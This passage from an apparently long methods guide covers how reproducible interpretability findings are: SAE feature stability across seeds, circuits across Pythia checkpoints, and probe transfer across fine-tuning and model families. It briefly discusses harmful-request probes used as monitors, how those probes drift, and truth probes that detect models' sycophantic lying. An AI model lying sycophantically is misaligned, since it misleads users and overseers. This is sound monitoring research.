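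Two SAEs trained on the same model are easier to compare than two models, because both describe the same activations and don't need a rotation to align them. Their features are still in an arbitrary order, however. Each feature has an encoder vector, which measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction in proportion to that strength.

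Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Such matches almost never happen by chance. Among F random vectors in d dimensions, the closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity with it of roughly √(2 ln F / d), which is about 0.16 for 32,768 features and 768 dimensions.

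Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same data. In the Pythia experiment the data was also in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Changing the data too might reduce the overlap. The share of features unique to one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

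A feature that occurs in only one SAE can still be easy to interpret, so a convincing description doesn't show that the feature would reappear if the SAE were retrained from another seed. Paulo and Belrose automatically generated a description of each feature and scored how well it predicted which passages would activate the feature. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72, but its cosine similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

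In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used many more seeds, training 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs.

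These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors, used smaller dictionaries, and studied the residual stream of another model. They also chose the closest vector instead of pairing vectors one-to-one, but this made little difference because both methods selected nearly the same matches.

That many seeds are needed only to sort features this finely. Five retrained SAEs are usually enough to tell whether one important feature is reasonably dependable. If the feature reappears in none of the five, its true chance of reappearing could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gives the lower bound for five successes.

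### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues investigated whether the directions behind unstable features really vanish from one SAE to the next. An SAE might instead divide the same part of the activation space in a different way each time. This example has three features per SAE:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
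| Second SAE | (2, −1, 2)/3 | (2, 2, −1)/3 | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |

The highest cosine similarity between any feature in the first row and any in the second is 2/3. At a threshold of 0.7, the SAEs have no features in common, although both sets of features span the same three-dimensional space.

To look for this in real SAEs, the researchers took the unstable features of one SAE and found the main directions that their decoder vectors span. Those directions accounted for nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as of the first SAE's own. The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

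The artificial data show that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't show that it explains every unstable feature in a language model. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors use, was about 60% of the total, compared with 80% for stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would also capture about 60% of the squared length of arbitrary vectors. A claim about a shared subspace should therefore include a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

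As a control for the stability of individual features, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and repeated the matching. Most of the stable features disappeared and unstable ones dominated over a wide range of thresholds. Automatically written descriptions could still score well, so their scores did not reliably distinguish the trained network from the random one. The control supports using stability as a test of individual features, but it does not test whether the subspaces are meaningful, because a random network's unstable features might also share a subspace.

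Removing unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction barely worsened the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones in the comparison. Word fragments came up in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. These results are reassuring for general descriptions of a model, but less so for safety work, because unstable features are active less often and a feature for a rare, dangerous behaviour could also have almost no effect on average.

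If a finding depends on an unstable feature, the researcher can try to restate it in terms of a subspace. They would define the subspace with each of several SAEs in turn, remove it from the activations, and check that the model's behaviour changes in the same way each time.

### Making SAEs more consistent

Using a different type of SAE can make features more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

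| Type of SAE | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU type, the oldest of the three, gave the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token, was less consistent than ReLU. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

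Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This method requires training every SAE in the pool first. Some features became less stable during the further training, which suggests that the less repeatable directions are useful for reconstruction.

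Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, changed the training itself. Let e be a feature's encoder vector and d its decoder vector. If an activation consists only of this feature at strength s, it equals sd. Ignoring biases, the SAE reads a strength of s(e·d) and writes back s(e·d)d, which is correct only if e·d = 1. Ordinary training leaves e·d free, and many features end up with a value near zero. Aligned training instead learns a vector z and calculates the encoder vector from it:

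e = z + [(1 − z·d)/(d·d)] d

Taking the dot product of both sides with d shows that e·d is always 1. In SAEs with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, aligned training gave more similar dictionaries across seeds, as measured by the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. Several features may share a neighbour, so a one-to-one pairing would be a useful check.

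### The dispute over shared initialisation

Another proposed remedy is the archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues, which ties each dictionary vector to points derived from the data. Brzozowski and Chung claim that its reported stability is an artefact. They say all the runs started from the same vectors, which came from one k-means clustering of the activations. SAEs that start with identical dictionaries may end with similar ones because training does not move the vectors far.

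Brzozowski and Chung present their evidence in a separate paper and are promoting a competing method, so an independent test would be valuable. In the first experiment, the experimenter would repeat the clustering for each archetypal SAE run, using a new seed and a new sample of activations. In the second, they would train ordinary SAEs from a single shared clustering. If the archetypal SAEs lost their advantage in the first experiment and the ordinary SAEs gained it in the second, the shared starting point would explain the advantage.

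The same problem can affect public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between adjacent layers. Anyone who reports a matching rate should state whether the SAEs shared their initial weights, and compare each trained dictionary with its initial values.

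When dictionaries are trained from a shared starting point, agreement between them is poor evidence that their features reflect something in the model, because the runs did not find those features independently. A shared starting point is fine if a team only wants dictionaries that are easy to compare.

### Using a dictionary on a retrained model

Matching decoder vectors is a much weaker test when the two SAEs were trained on different models than when they were trained on the same one, even if the SAEs started from different weights. Suppose network A represents cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1), and network B does the reverse. Both SAEs could have the same two decoder vectors, so every feature would have a perfect match, but A's cat feature would be matched with B's dog feature.

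A dictionary can also fail because of its encoder. Suppose a feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and the encoder vector (1, −1). If a word produces the activation (2, 0) in network A, the encoder outputs 2 and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. If the same word produces (2, 2) in network B, the encoder outputs 0, so the feature is inactive even though its decoder vector is unchanged.

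To test whether a dictionary works on another model, the researcher needs to run it on that model's activations and measure:

- the explained variance, compared with that of an SAE trained on the second model;
- whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models;
- whether removing or adding the feature changes the models' behaviour in the same way.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether an SAE trained on one seed of a model works on another, using nine seeds of Pythia-70M and a tiny model that processes brackets. An SAE from one seed had negative explained variance on another, so always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. After McCann aligned the activations with a Procrustes rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia, within 0.025 of its value on the original seed. If this result holds up, an SAE could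 be reused on a retrained model after one alignment that takes little compute.

But this is a single-author preprint, and two of its main results are hard to reconcile. McCann reports that the rotations between seeds look completely random, but also that 98% of the SAE features had a counterpart in the other seed with a decoder similarity above 0.5. On Pythia, the average similarity to the closest counterpart was 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should destroy such matches. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, the closest of several thousand unrelated vectors would have a similarity of only about 0.2. The reported agreement between different models is also much higher than Paulo and Belrose found between SAEs trained on the same model, although they used a less consistent type of SAE and a stricter threshold.

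Shared initialisation could explain the contradiction. If the SAEs for all the seeds started with the same decoder vectors and training changed those vectors only slightly, the SAEs would match however the models' activations were rotated. Features that never become active would be especially likely to keep their initial vectors. It is unclear whether McCann's SAEs shared their initial weights, so the 98% figure should not count as evidence that retrained models learn the same features. Separately, the main group of seeds for the bracket model shared frozen input and output weights, so it was not fully independent.

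The reconstruction results don't depend on the 98% figure, but they too need replication by someone else. One experiment could test both. For each of two Pythia seeds, the experimenter would train one SAE from a common set of initial weights and another from weights of its own, then compare the decoder vectors before and after alignment:

| Initial weights of the two SAEs | Similarity before alignment, if shared initialisation is the explanation | Similarity before alignment, if it is not |
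|---|---|---|
| The same | High | High |
| Different | About 0.2 | High |

If the features of models trained from different initial weights correspond up to a rotation, aligning the models' sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should raise their similarity to about that of two SAEs trained independently on one model.

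## Testing other checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

To compare models trained from different seeds, a researcher has to match their heads and undo rotations. A later version of the same network is easier to compare because training changes the weights gradually. Head 9.6 is still the same head a thousand steps later, and a direction in the residual stream usually keeps roughly the same meaning. A researcher can therefore test an old list of heads or an old probe, unchanged, on a new checkpoint.

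The finding may no longer hold, because developers keep training deployed models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. A study of only the final checkpoint can't show whether a mechanism has been present for most of training or appeared recently and might soon disappear. It can also lead researchers to mistake a leftover from earlier training for something the model still uses. *Position* gives the example of neurons that respond to a single output class. These once looked like a good way to interpret networks, but later work showed that they were a remnant of early training.

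### Choosing checkpoints and running the test

Mechanisms often form very early, so checkpoints should be closer together at the start. Pythia's developers saved copies after 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first after the start would come at about 15 billion tokens, by which time many attention heads have already specialised. *Start Making Sense(s)* used 20 checkpoints spaced roughly logarithmically, close enough together early in training to catch the sudden changes in how models handle ambiguous words. The smallest model was close to its final performance at step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training.

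That spacing is less suitable for finding when a mechanism disappears, because only five of the 20 checkpoints come after step 10,000, in the last 93% of the run. A researcher who wants to know whether a finding lasts should add evenly spaced checkpoints after that step.

1. Check that the saved copies really differ. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, left out Pythia-2.8B because of duplicate weights among its checkpoints. Identical copies give identical results, which look like perfect stability.
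2. Measure the behaviour at every checkpoint, and set aside those where the model can't do the task.
3. Freeze the original result, including the layer, the heads or edges, and the probe's weights and threshold. Apply it unchanged to the other checkpoints.
4. Repeat the whole search at each checkpoint with the same settings and circuit size. Measure the split-half ceiling at several checkpoints, because the noise may change during training.
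5. Report the frozen and fresh results as two separate curves.

The two curves can differ even when only the choice of layer is frozen. For Pythia-14M, *Start Making Sense(s)* used layer 3 throughout because it was the best layer at the end of training. Performance dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000, but the dip was smaller when the researchers used the best layer at each checkpoint, so part of the apparent decline came from keeping layer 3 when another layer performed better.

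### Circuits over 300 billion tokens

The main study of circuits during training is by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over a training run of 300 billion tokens, and also measured the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion. They used four tasks:

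| Task | Example | Prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 70 | Logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | 70 | Logit of one pronoun minus that of the other |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 200 | Probability of later years minus that of the rest |
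| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | 200 | Probability of matching verb forms minus that of the rest |

At each checkpoint, they scored every edge with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. They then tested the circuit's heads for known roles, for example by using the copy score to identify Name Movers.

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and all but the weakest ended with about the same performance. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On IOI, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned more like the 160-million-parameter model. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens and Name Movers between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the models learned IOI. Trott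 later found that heads that attend to the previous token also developed at consistent times across seeds.

The heads that filled these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Anyone who had studied the model at 20 billion tokens would have identified head 4.6 as a Name Mover, a role it did not have for the last 90% of training. Near the end of the run, head 5.9 lost its role of making the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", while head 11.0 took on more of that role. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable during these changes.

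To test whether the algorithm also remained stable, Tigges and colleagues broke the IOI circuit into three steps and used path patching to measure how much of each step the recognised heads carried out:

1. The effect of Name Movers and copy suppression heads (which lower the score of a repeated name) on the output.
2. The effect of S-Inhibition Heads on the Name Movers.
3. The effect of Induction and Duplicate Token Heads on the S-Inhibition Heads.

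Each score is a ratio. If ablating every head that feeds into the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and ablating only the S-Inhibition Heads lowers it by 1.2, the score for the second step is 60%. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly level in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. None shifted dramatically when heads changed roles.

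This is good evidence that the roles persist when the individual heads change, but the tests for those roles were loose. A head that affected the output needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a Name Mover, whereas all three Name Movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. For the third step, heads needed only an above-average score, although the researchers also checked their attention patterns by hand. Loose criteria raise the ratios by letting more heads count. Applying the same criteria to randomly chosen heads would give a baseline for judging the 50% figure.

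The algorithm was similar across sizes but not identical. The circuits in larger models had Duplicate Token Heads, but the one in Pythia-160M did not. Copy suppression heads also helped all these models, although such heads lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small.

The list of components in the circuit varied more. Tigges and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index between each checkpoint's components and those of earlier checkpoints, giving recent ones more weight. Larger models usually had more stable circuits, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. The researchers fixed the performance threshold rather than the number of edges, so circuit size could change, which also lowers the index and may explain some of the variation. The study also has no split-half ceiling, so some components may have entered or left the circuit because of noise near the cut-off.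 The changes in heads 4.6 and 5.9 don't depend on the cut-off, because the researchers tracked what those heads did.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. Only the greater-than correlation is significant at the 5% level, because there were about six model sizes and a correlation across six points must exceed roughly 0.81. If the duplicate weights in Pythia-2.8B already existed in 2024, they may also have made the largest model's circuits look more stable than they were.

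### What later studies add

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a less encouraging trend in OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family. They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured what share of its components appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. The result doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues, because they averaged over prompts before choosing a circuit, and an averaged circuit can keep the same structure while individual prompts rely on it less uniformly.

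They also tried to measure how much ablating each circuit hurt OLMo-2-1B, but its accuracy was around chance for most of training. Ablation can do little to lower accuracy that is already near chance, so the behaviour has to be measured before ablation.

Li and Subramani found that, in five fully trained models, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, mostly because they shared feed-forward blocks. An index of 0.6 between two checkpoints may therefore reflect little that is specific to the task. The researcher should compare it with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks at the same checkpoint.

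The effect of an intervention can also depend on the checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list that paired items with tasks, added distracting words, and asked for one item's task. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, they steered it away from its answer and towards either the correct answer or the one a probe read from its activations.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Corrected by steering towards the right answer | Corrected by steering towards the probe's answer | Corrected by a random direction |
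|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

This kind of steering corrects most errors at the end of training but not at step 1,000. Steering towards the right answer already worked at step 8,000, so the probe's poor results at that step don't mean the model couldn't be steered. In Pythia-6.9B, however, even steering towards the right answer improved more gradually, from 13% to 46% to 87%. The layer used also differed between checkpoints, so the curves mix changes in the model with changes in the method.

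### Probes after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers may train the base model on example answers or on people's preferences between answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a probe for harmful requests still works after a base model is fine-tuned. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors, an instruction-tuned version and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each probe was tested only on types of prompt missing from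 its training data. Tsatsos also trained a new probe on each successor as an upper bound for comparison.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Distilled version, base probe | Distilled version, own probe | Instruction-tuned version, base probe | Instruction-tuned version, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
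| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The base probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. They scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the successors' own probes in all eight cases, because harmful and harmless prompts had become slightly easier to separate in the successors.

The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. If a successor's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90, a base probe that is off by 30 degrees would still score about 0.87. On the distilled models, the base probes mostly did better than this formula predicts, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect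 the probe's output. Measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

A probe's false positive rate can also rise when its AUROC stays stable. On a second set of prompts, the base probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models with the same threshold. Tsatsos also ran every model on raw text, without the chat format that a deployed assistant would receive, so a team planning to reuse a probe should repeat the test in that format.

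Other kinds of probe may transfer less well. For example, Ying and colleagues' truth probes detected sycophantic lying better in base models than in chat models.

### Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and circuits

Tsatsos cites two studies that applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model to its chat version. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. But an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2B (first generation) reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and that the features were active in different patterns. A feature's label from the base model may therefore be wrong in the chat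 model even if the SAE as a whole still works.

How well SAEs transfer to a fine-tuned model can also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five layers from 1 to 23, but clearly less well at layer 27, the deepest tested.

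Some of the evidence on steering vectors comes from moving them from a post-trained model back to its base model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors from instruction-tuned models gave three base models 28% to 38% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used vectors that make a model perform a task without an instruction in the prompt. Vectors from post-trained models substantially raised accuracy in three base models. Neither result shows that a vector from a base model will keep its effect after further training.

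For circuits, Tsatsos cites Prakash and colleagues, who studied how a model tracks which object has which property. They found that the same components did this in the base and fine-tuned models, but more strongly after fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that the mechanism for refusing requests depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct one. A circuit for a general skill may be more likely to carry over to fine-tuned versions than one for the behaviour that post-training is meant to change.

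### Has the representation moved or disappeared?

When an old probe fails on a new checkpoint, refitting it on that checkpoint helps to explain why:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old direction still carries the information |
| Fails | Works | The information is still readable, but its representation has moved |
| Fails | Fails | The information has gone from that layer and position, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
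| Works | Fails | The refit went wrong, for example because it had too few examples |

The simplest shift adds the same amount to all of a probe's scores. The AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold no longer works, as can happen on a new topic. Moving the threshold fixes the probe.

Larger shifts in the activations require a map from the new activations to the old ones. The researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints and fits an affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant. Fitting it requires no labels. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), such a map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases where continued training had caused drift. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the Procrustes method for comparing seeds may not be enough here.

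Real results often don't fit a single row of the table. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model, Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the decline. They caution that this doesn't show how much of the information moved and how much was lost, because a refitted probe also depends on its training data. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that a refitted probe showed no clear trend during this training, so the loss that remained after refitting needs confirmation.

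Testing only a refitted probe would have hidden most of the problem from anyone using the original probe as a monitor. A refitted probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, because refitting lets it learn a new cue. On XSTest, a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.728, so a refitted probe could score well above chance even if the model had stopped representing harm. Nor does a refitted probe's good performance show that the model still uses the information. In the reinforcement learning run, the model's own accuracy on a harder version of the task fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps.

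Even if both probes fail, a researcher can't conclude that the information is lost without having searched widely for it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe at the input and after every layer and reports the best result, so an intact representation at any depth would count. The position in the text matters as much as the layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) looks for information about a text's authorship in six model families. In four of them, for at least one set of texts, even probes trained on the post-trained model performed worse than before post-training at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Probe performance changed little at the positions of the text itself, so testing only the last position would have made a change in how the model passes the information on look like a loss.

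## Testing other model sizes and families

Researchers have to search for the mechanism again in a model of another size or family, but not in a later checkpoint of the same model. That search can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true.

### How a test can break without refuting the claim

Larger models in a family usually have more layers, more heads and a wider residual stream, and they are more capable. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave four-option exam questions to three sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They scored each model by the letter (A to D) it ranked highest and, separately, by the answer text it ranked highest.

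| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would give a score of 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model apparently knew some of the answers but couldn't match them to their letters. It also did no better than guessing on an artificial test of that skill, which required no knowledge. Failing to find a letter-picking mechanism in this model would therefore give no evidence about the mechanism in the largest model.

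Two families can be equally good at a task and still differ in ways that break a test:

| Difference | Example of how it breaks a test |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser | A name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in another model, so a patch at one position replaces only half of it |
| Position encoding | GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, but Pythia and Llama rotate the queries and keys inside each head, so a test that looks for those vectors has nothing to find |
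| Attention variant | In Llama 3, several heads share the same keys and values, so patching one head's keys also changes its neighbours |
| Layout of a layer | In Pythia, the heads and the feed-forward network in a layer read the same input, so a path from one to the other within a layer exists in GPT-2 but not in Pythia |
| Training data | A model that seldom saw a certain text format may never have learned the behaviour |

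### A procedure

1. Identify the factor that the claim depends on and choose models that differ in it. For a claim about size, use several sizes from one family. For a claim about preference training, compare versions of one model before and after it. Two unrelated families differ in many ways at once, so a pass in both is informative but a failure in one doesn't reveal the cause.
2. Measure the behaviour in every model. If a model fails with the original prompt, try others before concluding that it can't do the task.
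3. Adapt the prompts to each tokeniser. For IOI, keep only the names that are single tokens in every model. Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening bracket, because the model would otherwise have spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.
4. Search for components by role and compare their relative depth. Counting from zero, layer 9 of GPT-2 small is 9/11 = 82% of the way through, which corresponds to about layer 19 in a model with 24 layers.
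5. Measure the split-half ceiling separately in each model, because the noise differs. Circuits in the Llama models, for example, were mostly less stable than those in GPT-2 small.
6. Run a positive control, meaning a case in which the method ought to succeed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report on changes to their activations. To check that the test could detect this ability, the researchers ran it on a model that had been through training to notice such changes. It scored a d′ of 5.15, which is almost perfect.
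7. If nothing turns up, report how large an effect the test could have missed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this with an equivalence bound, which is more informative than the statement that a difference was not significant.

### Heads that recur, and a method that scaled

Researchers discovered induction heads in models with two layers and no feed-forward networks, where they could work out what a head did from its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the search to large models, where that analysis is much harder. The paper therefore defined induction heads by their copying behaviour alone, which anyone can test for in a new model of any size. In 2023, Gould and colleagues took a similar approach to successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, and found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.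 Tigges and colleagues found components with the same roles in Pythia models of different sizes.

Lieberum and colleagues applied the standard methods to a harder case, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, and found that they still worked. 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the score of the correct answer's letter, and patching them all together recovered almost all of the model's performance. They included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct answer's letter and copy it to the output.

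The researchers had less success explaining what determines which letter these heads attend to. On ordinary questions, they could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and those dimensions seemed to encode a place in a list, such as "third item". When they replaced A to D with random letters, this account only partly explained the heads' behaviour. The method and the heads' role therefore held up better than the description of what information the heads use. The choice of questions also favoured the model, since the researchers had picked six exam topics on which it did particularly well.

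### A comparison of twelve models that changed an explanation

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also claims that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offers a rival explanation. It identifies heads in the model GPT-J that carry a compact representation of the task, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. Some of these function-vector heads attended to the example answers much as an induction head would, but did not behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens.

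In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they showed each model ten examples of a task with shuffled answers. They replaced one head's output with its average from properly labelled prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Then they ablated the top heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to find the heads.

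Ablating function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than ablating induction heads in all 12 models. Ablating induction heads also did some damage, but this result was partly misleading because ablating many of them also removed some of the function-vector mechanism. Few heads were in the top 2% on both measures, but each kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other's measure. The researchers then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads.

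The gap in importance between the two kinds of head widened with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally. Testing only that model would not have revealed the difference. The spared 2% of heads is one head in Pythia-70M and about 20 in Pythia-6.9B, which could exaggerate the trend if larger models don't need proportionally more function-vector heads. This can't explain the whole trend, because the gap also widened when the researchers spared no heads.

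The conflict with the 2022 paper came mainly from a difference in measures. That paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. Induction heads exist in models of many sizes, but the claim that they drive learning from examples did not hold when the measure and scale changed.

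### Counting characters in open models

Anthropic and other companies publish findings about models whose weights they keep private. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments, so they test the findings on open models. This changes the size and family of the model, and usually the tools as well.

One such finding, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, concerns how models break lines in text with a fixed line width. A model has to track how many characters it has written since the last break, and the team found that this count follows a curved path through the model's activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same pattern in five open model families. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters, tested whether each model predicted the line breaks, and trained probes to read the count at each layer.

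Some tokenisers merge a line break with neighbouring spaces or other characters. T-Tech therefore counted any token containing a line break and summed the probabilities of all such tokens. R² below is the share of the variation in the count that the best probe explained.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (across four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
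| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

In most of the models, the average activations for each count formed a smooth path, mostly within three dimensions. This is good evidence that the geometry is not specific to Claude. Its location did differ, because Anthropic had found the strongest signal in very early layers, while T-Tech never found it in the first two. The best layers had different numbers but similar relative depths. Layer 3 of 12 in Pythia-160M, layer 6 of 24 in Pythia-410M and layer 11 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B are all about a quarter of the way through.

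T-Tech interprets the differences in accuracy as differences in how strongly the families represent line structure. The two Pythia models don't fit this interpretation, because probes could read the count equally well from both, but the larger model predicted nearly twice as many line breaks. The probes also don't show that any of these models uses the count to place a break.

Size doesn't explain the results either. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.6 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than Pythia-410M. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. This is plausible, but the two families also have different tokenisers and position encodings. A proper test would train one architecture on the same text with and without fixed line widths.

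### Planning a rhyme

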